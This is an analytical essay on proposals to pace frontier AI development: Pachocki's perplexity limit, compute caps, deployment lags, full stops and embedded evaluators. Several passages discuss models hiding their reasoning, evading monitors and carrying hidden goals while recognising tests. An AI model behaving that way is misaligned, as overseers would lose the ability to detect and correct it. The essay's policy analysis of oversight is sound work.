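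Better pretraining also brings the risk that most worried Pachocki, since models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning. Kaplan acknowledges this, noting that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less readable, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He answers that labs can also use stronger pretrained models as monitors. This would help labs detect misbehavior that shows in a model's actions, but not reasoning that the model never wrote down.

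Kaplan and Pachocki are therefore worried about different parts of the same risk:

chance of undetected misbehaviour = chance of misbehaviour × chance that monitors miss it

Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to make models misbehave more often, because labs would rely more on reinforcement learning. Pachocki expects monitors to miss a larger share of misbehaviour as loss falls. Suppose that with a cap, a model misbehaves in 4% of risky situations and monitors miss 10% of those cases, so misbehaviour goes undetected in 0.4% of risky situations. Without a cap, it misbehaves in only 2%, but monitors miss 30% of those cases, so the undetected rate is 0.6% and the cap is safer. If monitors missed only 15% of cases without a cap, the undetected rate would drop to 0.3%, and Kaplan would be right that a cap on pretraining alone carries the greater risk. Nobody has published measurements of both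 factors with and without a cap, so his conclusion is a judgement call.

### Would "other measurements" solve the problem?

Pachocki anticipated part of Kaplan's criticism. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that he named: labs are difficult to compare, the floor is unknown, perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining, and it is detached from evaluations people can act on. He wanted to base the limits on "other measurements" as well as perplexity.

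A second measurement could close the gap that Kaplan found. Suppose the labs had agreed to both a minimum loss of 0.88 and a maximum AECI score of 140. The loss limit would have barred GPT-4.5, and the AECI limit would have barred o1 and o3. GPT-4o would have met both. Labs would also have had less reason to switch to reinforcement learning, because its gains would have counted towards the AECI limit.

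Loss would still be useful in such an agreement, because a lab can measure it before spending months on post-training. It could also reveal a strong pretrained model whose abilities the lab had not yet drawn out. But the limit on finished models would be the main restraint on reinforcement learning, and Pachocki did not explicitly propose such a limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that labs should allow all post-training. The essay can be read either way.

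The order in which labs adopted the measurements would matter too. Of these, Pachocki published figures only for loss, so negotiators could easily start with it and leave the rest for later. Labs would then have the incentive that worries Kaplan until negotiators agreed on the other measurements.

Larsen and colleagues, who wrote two days before Kaplan, would extend the proposal to cover the gap rather than reject it. They worry mainly that an incomplete rule might crowd out a better one, but they think the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs that risk. Kaplan's argument is a more serious objection to the proposal, because if reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route, an incomplete limit could do harm even if no better rule were available.

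Policymakers had faced a similar problem before. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI laws were largely based on the assumption that labs would make progress by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. Caputo was right about the turn to reasoning, but a year later pretraining began to improve quickly again. A rule that covers only one stage of training can become outdated each time researchers find faster gains in another.

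### Progress that builds up during a pause

Even a limit that covered finished models would let research continue. Stein-Perlman objected that while labs obeyed a limit on the models they trained, they would "keep accumulating algorithmic progress". They could work out better training methods on small models and save them for later. If someone then stole the methods, or the agreement ended, the accumulated progress could produce a sudden jump in what models can do. He gave the example of China stealing all of it, which he thought would probably end the pacing abruptly.

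The size of the jump depends on how fast research continues. Suppose OpenAI stops at a loss of 0.70 for six months, while its researchers keep finding improvements at the current rate of 0.156 a year. Those improvements are enough to lower the loss by 0.078, so the next large training run takes it to about 0.62. If that run lasts two months, OpenAI reaches 0.62 only two months later than it would have without a limit. It also gets there in one step, so safety researchers have no intermediate models to study.

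This example probably overstates how much a lab could save up. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and a lab that could not train a large model would not find out which. But Pachocki's limits would not stop labs from using their existing models for research. He fears an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If that happened, unused progress would build up fastest when the limit mattered most. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also raised the problem that labs could spend the time finding better ways to train.

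Theft is a particular concern because a training method can be much easier to copy than a data centre. If Kaplan is right that developers could stay at the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations per training run, a thief would also need less hardware to use a stolen method.

Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an "overhang" and say that almost every plan for slowing AI creates one. If labs move computing power away from research, they can move it back. If they delay using a new model, its abilities are available as soon as the delay ends. They note that a limit on perplexity alone leaves a slightly smaller overhang than a limit on general ability, because labs can still use their improvements in post-training. This creates a trade-off, because closing the gap that Kaplan identified would make the overhang somewhat larger.

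Pachocki's plan for successive limits offers some protection. If the labs met the first milestone and the next limit stood at 0.66, the lab in the example would have to stop there instead of going straight to 0.62. But the plan would work only while the labs kept to the agreement, and it would not protect against theft or a company that broke away.

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. Six months would be valuable if researchers used them to build a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. If they made little progress, the labs would face the same decision with more powerful training methods ready to use.

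## What did critics want instead?

Most critics also wanted AI development to slow down but disagreed with Pachocki about what to limit. Stein-Perlman, who had called perplexity easy to game, wrote under Davidmanheim's post that it is "crucial to limit AI R&D", not just training runs or model abilities. His first choice was a cap on the computing power labs use for this research. His second was a "deployment lag", a delay before a lab can use a new model in its own research. Manheim wanted to begin by stopping all training, while Kaplan proposed tracking several measures together.

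### A cap on research computing power

Stein-Perlman linked to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a plan from the AI Futures Project published five days before Pachocki's essay. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a lab's computing power that goes into making models more capable. That work includes training stronger models, preparing data, experimenting with algorithms and running AI systems that help with any of these. Research that improves both safety and capabilities also counts towards the limit.

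Each lab would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, how long it ran, and which hardware, model and data it used. Because newer chips do more work per hour, the lab would convert the hours into a common unit. It would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report.

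Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with an imaginary lab:

| Use of computing power | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

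The limit applies to the first two rows, which together fall from 66% to 20%. Most of the computing power this frees goes to customers, so the lab could earn money from it.

An equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of how much such a cut would slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to separate the contributions of researchers and chips:

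software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labour, including work by AI systems, stayed the same, cutting computing power from 66% to 20% would reduce the rate of progress to (20/66)^0.45, or 58% of what it was. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If all labour fell in proportion to computing power, progress would drop to 30% of its former rate. The real figure would probably lie between the two, depending on how much of the work people still do.

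In the version of the plan on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress they expect once AI automates AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable system.

A cap on a share also loosens in absolute terms as a lab buys more chips. If a lab's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the total would match its old research budget after

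ln(66/20) / ln 3 ≈ 1.1 years

Without the cap, the research budget would have tripled too, so the lab would stay about 13 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The cap would slow research but not stop it at any particular level.

The audit is the weakest part of the plan. Dean and Larsen concede that a lab determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. The lab might rent chips elsewhere or mislabel capabilities research, and some of its staff might do this without telling its leaders. They argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing power, a lab that reported using 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admitted.

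Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether cutting capabilities research is what makes a lab safer. Gan, an economist, built a model in which a lab divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This result is almost the reverse of Dean and Larsen's example, in which customers gain the most. Gan assumes, however, that safety research steadily reduces the danger as labs give it more computing power. If safety research needs time more than chips, cutting capabilities research becomes more valuable.

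### Why a limit on each training run is different

Existing laws count the operations in a single training run. A limit of 10^26 operations would restrict little, since McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, so leaving out reinforcement learning does not explain why it is so low.

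A rough calculation shows why a cap on the lab's total would still bind. Suppose that a lab has a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The lab has about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would use 0.8% of them. If the lab spent 66% of its computing power on capabilities research, it could do about 83 such runs a year. Capping that share at 20% would reduce the number to 25, while a limit of 10^26 operations per run would still allow all 83.

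Anthropic's largest models may be an exception. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that McCandlish spoke only of "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more. A limit on each run might therefore have restricted the largest models but not the rest of the company's research. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a per-run limit only as a backstop to a hard cap on total research computing power, with a progressive tax on research below the cap.

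The disclosure is worse news for international agreements. backslashN worried about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a global slowdown. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, a smaller hidden cluster could be dangerous. On the figures above, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than ten months.

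Nesov answered that it depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that a model as strong as Fable 5 would need about 10^26 operations even with this year's better methods. That would give inspectors something to look for, but only until the methods improved again.

### A delay before using new models

A deployment lag restricts which models a lab can use for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines an X-month lag as a rule that a lab can only do this research with models that are at least X months old, or no more capable than those it had trained X months ago. The paper also discusses a "freeze", which permanently bars labs from using models above a chosen level of ability for the research.

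A lag would slow the cycle in which a new model helps build the next one. Suppose a lab trains a better model every three months and relies on the newest one for all its research. A two-month lag would stretch the cycle to five months. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the lag.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of a version that Amodei proposed on 30 November. Amodei suggested an initial "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model could help improve future ones. In Lifland's model, starting this in January 2027 and applying it to every small improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer, probably because each generation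 of models has to wait again.

Amodei said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Lifland's model predicts delays of about two and four weeks if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are median estimates from a single model with wide uncertainty, but they support Stein-Perlman's view that slowing research matters more than holding back a training run.

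A lag alone doesn't limit how much computing power a lab uses, so the lab could run many more copies of an older model. Checking a lag is also harder than it looks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors would have to confirm that no internal job used a restricted model and that researchers weren't getting the same help from the public version or a competitor's model. These checks require nearly the same records as a compute cap.

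Extending the lag to public releases would make it harder to evade, because labs could not use the public version instead. But *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that the public would then understand less about what labs could do, outside safety researchers would have weaker models to study and work with, and fewer people would have access to the most advanced AI. A lag on internal research alone would avoid these problems.

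elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they could change their minds. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag helps more in the long run. They also report that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to moving computing power away from research. Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which a risk assessment decides whether a lab may use a model.

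### A full stop until there are rules

Manheim agreed with Stein-Perlman that limiting pretraining alone would not be enough. He thought the first step should be to stop all training until there were agreed rules, because the risk is high and nobody knows how close the danger is.

Unlike a limit on perplexity, a literal stop would cover post-training and slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers usually test a new training method by training a small model with it. Customers could keep using existing models, but developers could no longer update them, even to fix a safety problem.

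The rule is simpler to write than a cap because nobody has to decide which research improves capabilities. Auditors would still have to tell training apart from ordinary use, which is harder with reinforcement learning. Much of its computing power goes into running a model on practice tasks so that the training program can score the results. A lab could disguise this stage as internal use and hide the updates that follow.

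Under Manheim's proposal, the labs would have to agree on rules before the stop ended, but they would not first have to prove that a stronger model was safe. This would put pressure on them to negotiate, since none of them could train anything until they agreed. The labs that lose the most from waiting would also have a reason to accept weak rules quickly, while a lab that benefits from the stop could drag out the talks.

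Manheim did not say how to deal with developers who refused to stop. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states could then build advanced AI first. Lifland accepts this is a danger but would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. Negotiators would then seek an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless of what the US offered, Lifland would restart American development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

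*AI Futures Project's How to pace the US frontier* describes a more modest request from earlier in the year. In an open letter, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. They did not ask for an immediate stop, and their request implies that the technical and legal means to enforce one did not yet exist.

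### Kaplan's set of measures

Kaplan wanted to keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of the risks it misses. According to 机器之心, labs would also track the overall ability of finished models, using an index such as ECI, and how much AI accelerates AI research, including how involved people remain. They would also test for monitor evasion, a model's ability to do something forbidden without its monitoring systems detecting it.

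A capability index of finished models would capture the gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss misses. Kaplan also thinks it would be harder for labs to manipulate. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a lab can make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. To look weaker on a capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and he expects auditors to catch lies more easily.

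That commercial pressure doesn't apply to a model that a lab uses only internally. The lab could give outsiders a weakened version and keep the full one for its researchers without losing customers. Recursive self-improvement would also begin with internal models, so the index is least reliable for the models Kaplan most needs it to cover.

The speed of AI research is closer to what he wants to control, since he writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". But it is hard to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If labs had agreed to stop at a doubling, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic had reached the limit.

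Researchers also disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR attributed 80% of it to AI, according to Tadepalli, who argues that the true share is below half. Once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips caused some of the speed-up. Tadepalli concludes that if extra chips explain much of the speed-up, a compute cap would have more effect on it.

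Independent evaluators working inside the labs would check these measures. 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, and that the evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, including access to unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside a lab could also inspect its procedures, for example to check whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

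Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this arrangement because it hopes to provide such evaluators. But *Apollo Research's Principles for Embedded Evaluations (2026)* warns that the evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. To prevent this, Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims and evaluators to report publicly whether those claims hold up. Even then, someone has to decide which result would require a lab to stop, and give somebody the power to enforce that decision.

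### What would justify lifting a limit?

Another of Stein-Perlman's objections to Pachocki's plan applies to any limit that ends once labs meet a safety condition. He wrote that nobody knows how to get "strong evidence that it's safe to resume", even if it is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon.

Pachocki asked for something less demanding. His example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, would help researchers see better what models are doing, but it would not prove that the next model was safe. 机器之心 reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have seen signs that the written reasoning of their recent models is becoming harder to monitor, which supports his choice of problem.

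The same findings make Stein-Perlman's objection stronger. The existing monitors are losing reliability before anyone has a replacement, and a replacement would need to be very reliable to settle whether a model was safe. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. They use an audit that catches 60% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still

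(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the audit caught 99% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to 1%.

Researchers would also have to know that the audit was that good. They could build flaws into test models on purpose and count how many the audit found. For them to be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of such flaws, it would have to find about 300 in a row. Even that would be weak evidence that the audit could catch flaws that arise by accident in a stronger model, especially one that recognises when someone is testing it.

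Pachocki's best answer is that his limits come in steps. Before moving from a loss of 0.70 to, say, 0.66, labs would need a monitor that worked on models slightly stronger than their current ones, not evidence that superintelligence was safe. They could test the monitor again before the next step. This is reasonable if abilities grow gradually, but Pachocki expects surprising new ones to appear.

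The AI Futures Project's researchers prefer limits that don't depend on such evidence. Lifland calls a rule such as a 10% compute cap "unconditional" if it applies throughout the period of rapid progress, regardless of the labs' safety test results. A lab could not escape the cap with a persuasive risk assessment, but the cap also would not tighten automatically if a model turned out to be dangerous. Lifland therefore also wants governments to be able to block risky models, but admits that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed decisions.

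Larsen and colleagues also gave Pachocki's proposal its most detailed support. They judged it "good, but less good than other pacing proposals", and would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. But they analysed a simpler version, in which labs would train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, but would not have to reach a safety milestone before training them later. Because they think labs should slow down now, they are not very worried that nobody knows which perplexity would be dangerous.

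That determines when a slowdown should begin, but not when it should end. Lifland believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in the next year or two. An unconditional cap can stay in place for those years without a safety test, but progress continues under it, and someone will eventually have to decide whether the next model is safe to build.

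If Stein-Perlman is right that good evidence is a long way off, Pachocki's proposal could be stricter than a 15% compute cap. A demanding milestone would hold labs at the first limit for years, while the cap would let them keep improving their models slowly. Labs would also have a strong incentive to accept a weaker milestone, which Pachocki's wording would allow.

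## Did any other lab say it would join?

Anthropic is the only other AI developer known to have answered Pachocki's proposal, and it did not commit to a limit on perplexity. Newsroom America and The Rupture Brief both covered the proposal on 7 December 2026, fifteen days after the essay appeared, and the only rival lab's reply they mention is Anthropic's.

There was also no agreement to sign, and because Pachocki had not named a first limit or a start date, a lab that wanted to join would have had to choose its own limit. It could still support the proposal by welcoming the idea, publishing figures that other labs could compare with their own, or agreeing on a measure. These steps would make a limit easier to negotiate, but only a commitment to stop would hold development back.

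| Lab | Welcomed the idea | Published comparable data | Agreed on a measure | Committed to a limit | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed it | Published its scores, but on private code | Proposed perplexity and "other measurements" | Named no level | 22 November, Pachocki |
| Anthropic | Yes, with reservations | Published its scores, but on private code | Offered to work on shared measures | No | 4 December, Kaplan |
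| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the main Chinese developers | No reply reported | No reply reported | No reply reported | No reply reported | 7 December, Newsroom America and The Rupture Brief |

The companies in the last row may have been preparing a reply or talking to OpenAI in private, so the row does not mean that they refused. Even Anthropic, which had been asking for a slowdown since September, took twelve days to publish its answer.

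### What did Anthropic agree to?

Amodei welcomed OpenAI's figures before Anthropic had published its own. According to Newsroom America, he called them one step towards a yardstick for capabilities, so he was praising the disclosure, not a limit.

On 30 November, Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic considered perplexity a poor metric, it should explain why. He complained that the company had said it preferred evaluations of capabilities without naming a concrete alternative. Kaplan's post four days later met most of this request by giving both objections and alternatives.

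Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures, which a lab could accept without accepting any limit based on them. oaoage adds that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep helping the outside evaluators who audit developers' work. How much the sharing helps will depend on whether the labs also agree on a common test text.

Kaplan seems to have a different use for the measures in mind. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he thinks they could work with Amodei's proposed waiting period, the delay before a lab may use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the wait to apply only to significantly stronger models, so somebody would have to measure how much stronger a new model is. Loss could help with that even if no lab treated it as a limit.

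Anthropic did restrict itself in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes voluntary actions that he calls first steps and hopes to formalise over time. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives details of two. Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it would meet safety standards. It will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei thinks even this short wait would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

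These restrictions end under different conditions than a common limit would. The wait ends after 14 days, whether or not anyone has become better at monitoring the model. The six-week delay has a safety purpose, but it covers one model at one company. Anthropic did not tie either restriction to a loss score or to what its rivals do.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to slow down, but Anthropic might also find Pachocki's kind of limit hard to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September appeal, Amodei (2026) asked for limits on the *rate* of unchecked progress and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under Pachocki's rule, a lab that reached the limit would have to stop there until it met the milestone, which could take years. Amodei still opposed a pause in November, although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody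 could build AI safely.

### Earlier statements by the other labs

Before November, several of the labs in the last row of the table had taken a position on slowing down. Their statements give some idea of where a negotiation would start, though they are not replies to Pachocki.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that xAI founder Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, as did Altman. Meta's Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown that week.

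On 29 September, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists their commitments as internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. OpenAI presented a discussion of perplexity as a way to further the accord's goals. By signing, Google, Meta and xAI agreed to work on safety standards in general, so OpenAI could raise perplexity with them as a possible standard without starting a new forum.

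However, the accord is a poor basis for an actual limit. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and a company could keep all of those promises without ever slowing down.

### What would help labs to join

Many of the people who would have to carry out a limit already support the general idea. In an open letter from late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back work on tools for pacing AI development, according to the AI Futures Project. Pachocki also signed it, The Next Web reports. His essay can be read as an attempt to supply one of those tools.

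The letter's signatories addressed the government rather than their own companies, and the letter does not bind any employer. But a lab that wanted to join would probably meet less resistance from its researchers than it would have a year earlier.

Labs would also need a way to check one another, and they had made more progress on this than on any other part of an agreement. The first step of Amodei's September plan was for each company to admit a team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called admitting them the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed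 with Amodei on it in September, and OpenAI had made the same commitment by December.

Such evaluators could settle critics' doubts about self-scoring by watching a lab run the test. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes, in a reaction Mowshowitz reprints. OpenAI backed the use of outside evaluators in September and proposed the limit in November, but neither Pachocki's essay nor the one by Altman and Brockman mentions having the evaluators enforce it.

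Competition for staff may help too. Amodei says Anthropic uses it to spread safety practices. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider strategy a "race to the top".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this clever but has doubts. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. He also objects that the strategy works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which pushes others to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

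The events of the autumn suggest that labs copy each other's openness. Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its own, and OpenAI adopted the evaluators Anthropic had proposed. The labs gave up relatively little by doing this. A lab that copied a rival's promise to stop training would give up much more, and pressure from job candidates might not be enough to persuade it.

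### What stands in the way

Amodei wrote in his September plan that some forms of coordination between companies would be effective for pacing but "legally challenging", and would need the government's support. His outline of the plan does not say which laws are the problem. The most likely obstacle is competition law, because competitors who agree to hold back products restrict what customers can buy, whatever their motive.

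How a limit is adopted could therefore matter. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt "individually." A company probably takes less legal risk by publishing its own stopping rule than by negotiating one with its rivals. But a lab acting alone has no assurance that others will follow, which is the problem a common limit was meant to solve.

Legislation would avoid both difficulties. Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. If Congress passed such a law, Google and Meta would have to comply even if they had not wanted to join. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. He does not think liability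 alone can keep AI safe.

Fear of losing ground to a rival is another obstacle, and Pachocki himself gives it as the reason why a company should not have to act alone. How much a lab would lose depends on the type of limit. Suppose that the first limit is 0.70 and both labs use the same test. The leader's best model is at 0.732, a rival's is at 0.760, and each improves by 0.156 a year, OpenAI's recent rate. They reach the limit after

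(0.732 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years, or about 2.5 months

(0.760 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months

The leader then has to wait about two months for the rival to catch up. A speed limit that slowed both labs to the same rate would keep the gap at 0.028. Pachocki's limit therefore hurts whoever is ahead the most, and a lab that is behind in pretraining has a commercial reason to accept it. The leader could still keep an advantage in post-training, or save up better methods to use after the limit is lifted.

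This matters because both companies are suspected of wanting limits that protect their own positions. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Many readers were harsher. InfoQ took its headline from a user who hoped Google would crush both companies, and quoted another who thought the two wanted protection from Google, open models and China. The suspicion would be more justified if a rule kept companies in their current order than if it let the others catch up.

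The same fear extends to China, because a limit that only American labs kept would let Chinese developers close the gap, as the rival does in the example above. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and coordination with them is the last of the three steps in his September plan. Pachocki also wants companies to cooperate both at home and abroad.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways of holding China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills for this purpose and wants to keep export controls on chips. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to "distill" (train their own models on the outputs). This is plausible for a long slowdown, but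 a short one would have less effect, because a developer that is behind can keep learning from existing American models until it catches up.

### Do the labs really want to slow down?

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that the labs have a genuine desire to slow down. There is a fair amount of evidence that he is right about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies held back work on their strongest models in the autumn, and their leaders have asked for rules that would apply to their own companies.

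Some of their employees go further. According to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and others whether to train new ones at all. Axios based its report on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Keeping a model inside the company would not satisfy Pachocki, who worries about AI systems that do a lab's own research.

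Both companies are also still working towards the automated AI research they fear. OpenAI has called a fully automated researcher its "North Star", according to Newsroom America, and The Next Web gives March 2028 as Altman's target date for building one. Anthropic says it uses Claude to help train later versions of Claude. When Anthropic published figures on its research in September, it said it would expect them to change if labs coordinated on pacing, which implies that it was not yet working at the pace it would choose if others slowed down too.

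The desire Pachocki describes has so far had a limited effect on what the labs plan to build. That doesn't prove bad faith, because a lab that wants everyone to slow down, but expects no other lab to, might behave the same way.

Beyond these two companies, his claim has much less support. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, like Zuckerberg, saw no need in September for an industry-wide slowdown. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that a company should pause if it finds a product is unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia doesn't compete with the labs, but it sells them the chips they train on and would lose business if they trained less. Musk's favourable response to Amodei is some evidence for the claim. Pachocki may also know more about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Chinese developers from private conversations than the public record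 shows.

A lab could back up his claim without waiting for a treaty or a law by promising to stop at a specific level of perplexity if certain rivals promised the same. A lab that truly prefers a joint stop would risk little, because the promise would have no effect until those rivals made it too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have made such a promise.

The other labs have a respectable reason to hesitate, since a lab may sincerely want to stop short of the dangerous level and still not know what perplexity that is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could destroy humanity, remarked after seeing OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.
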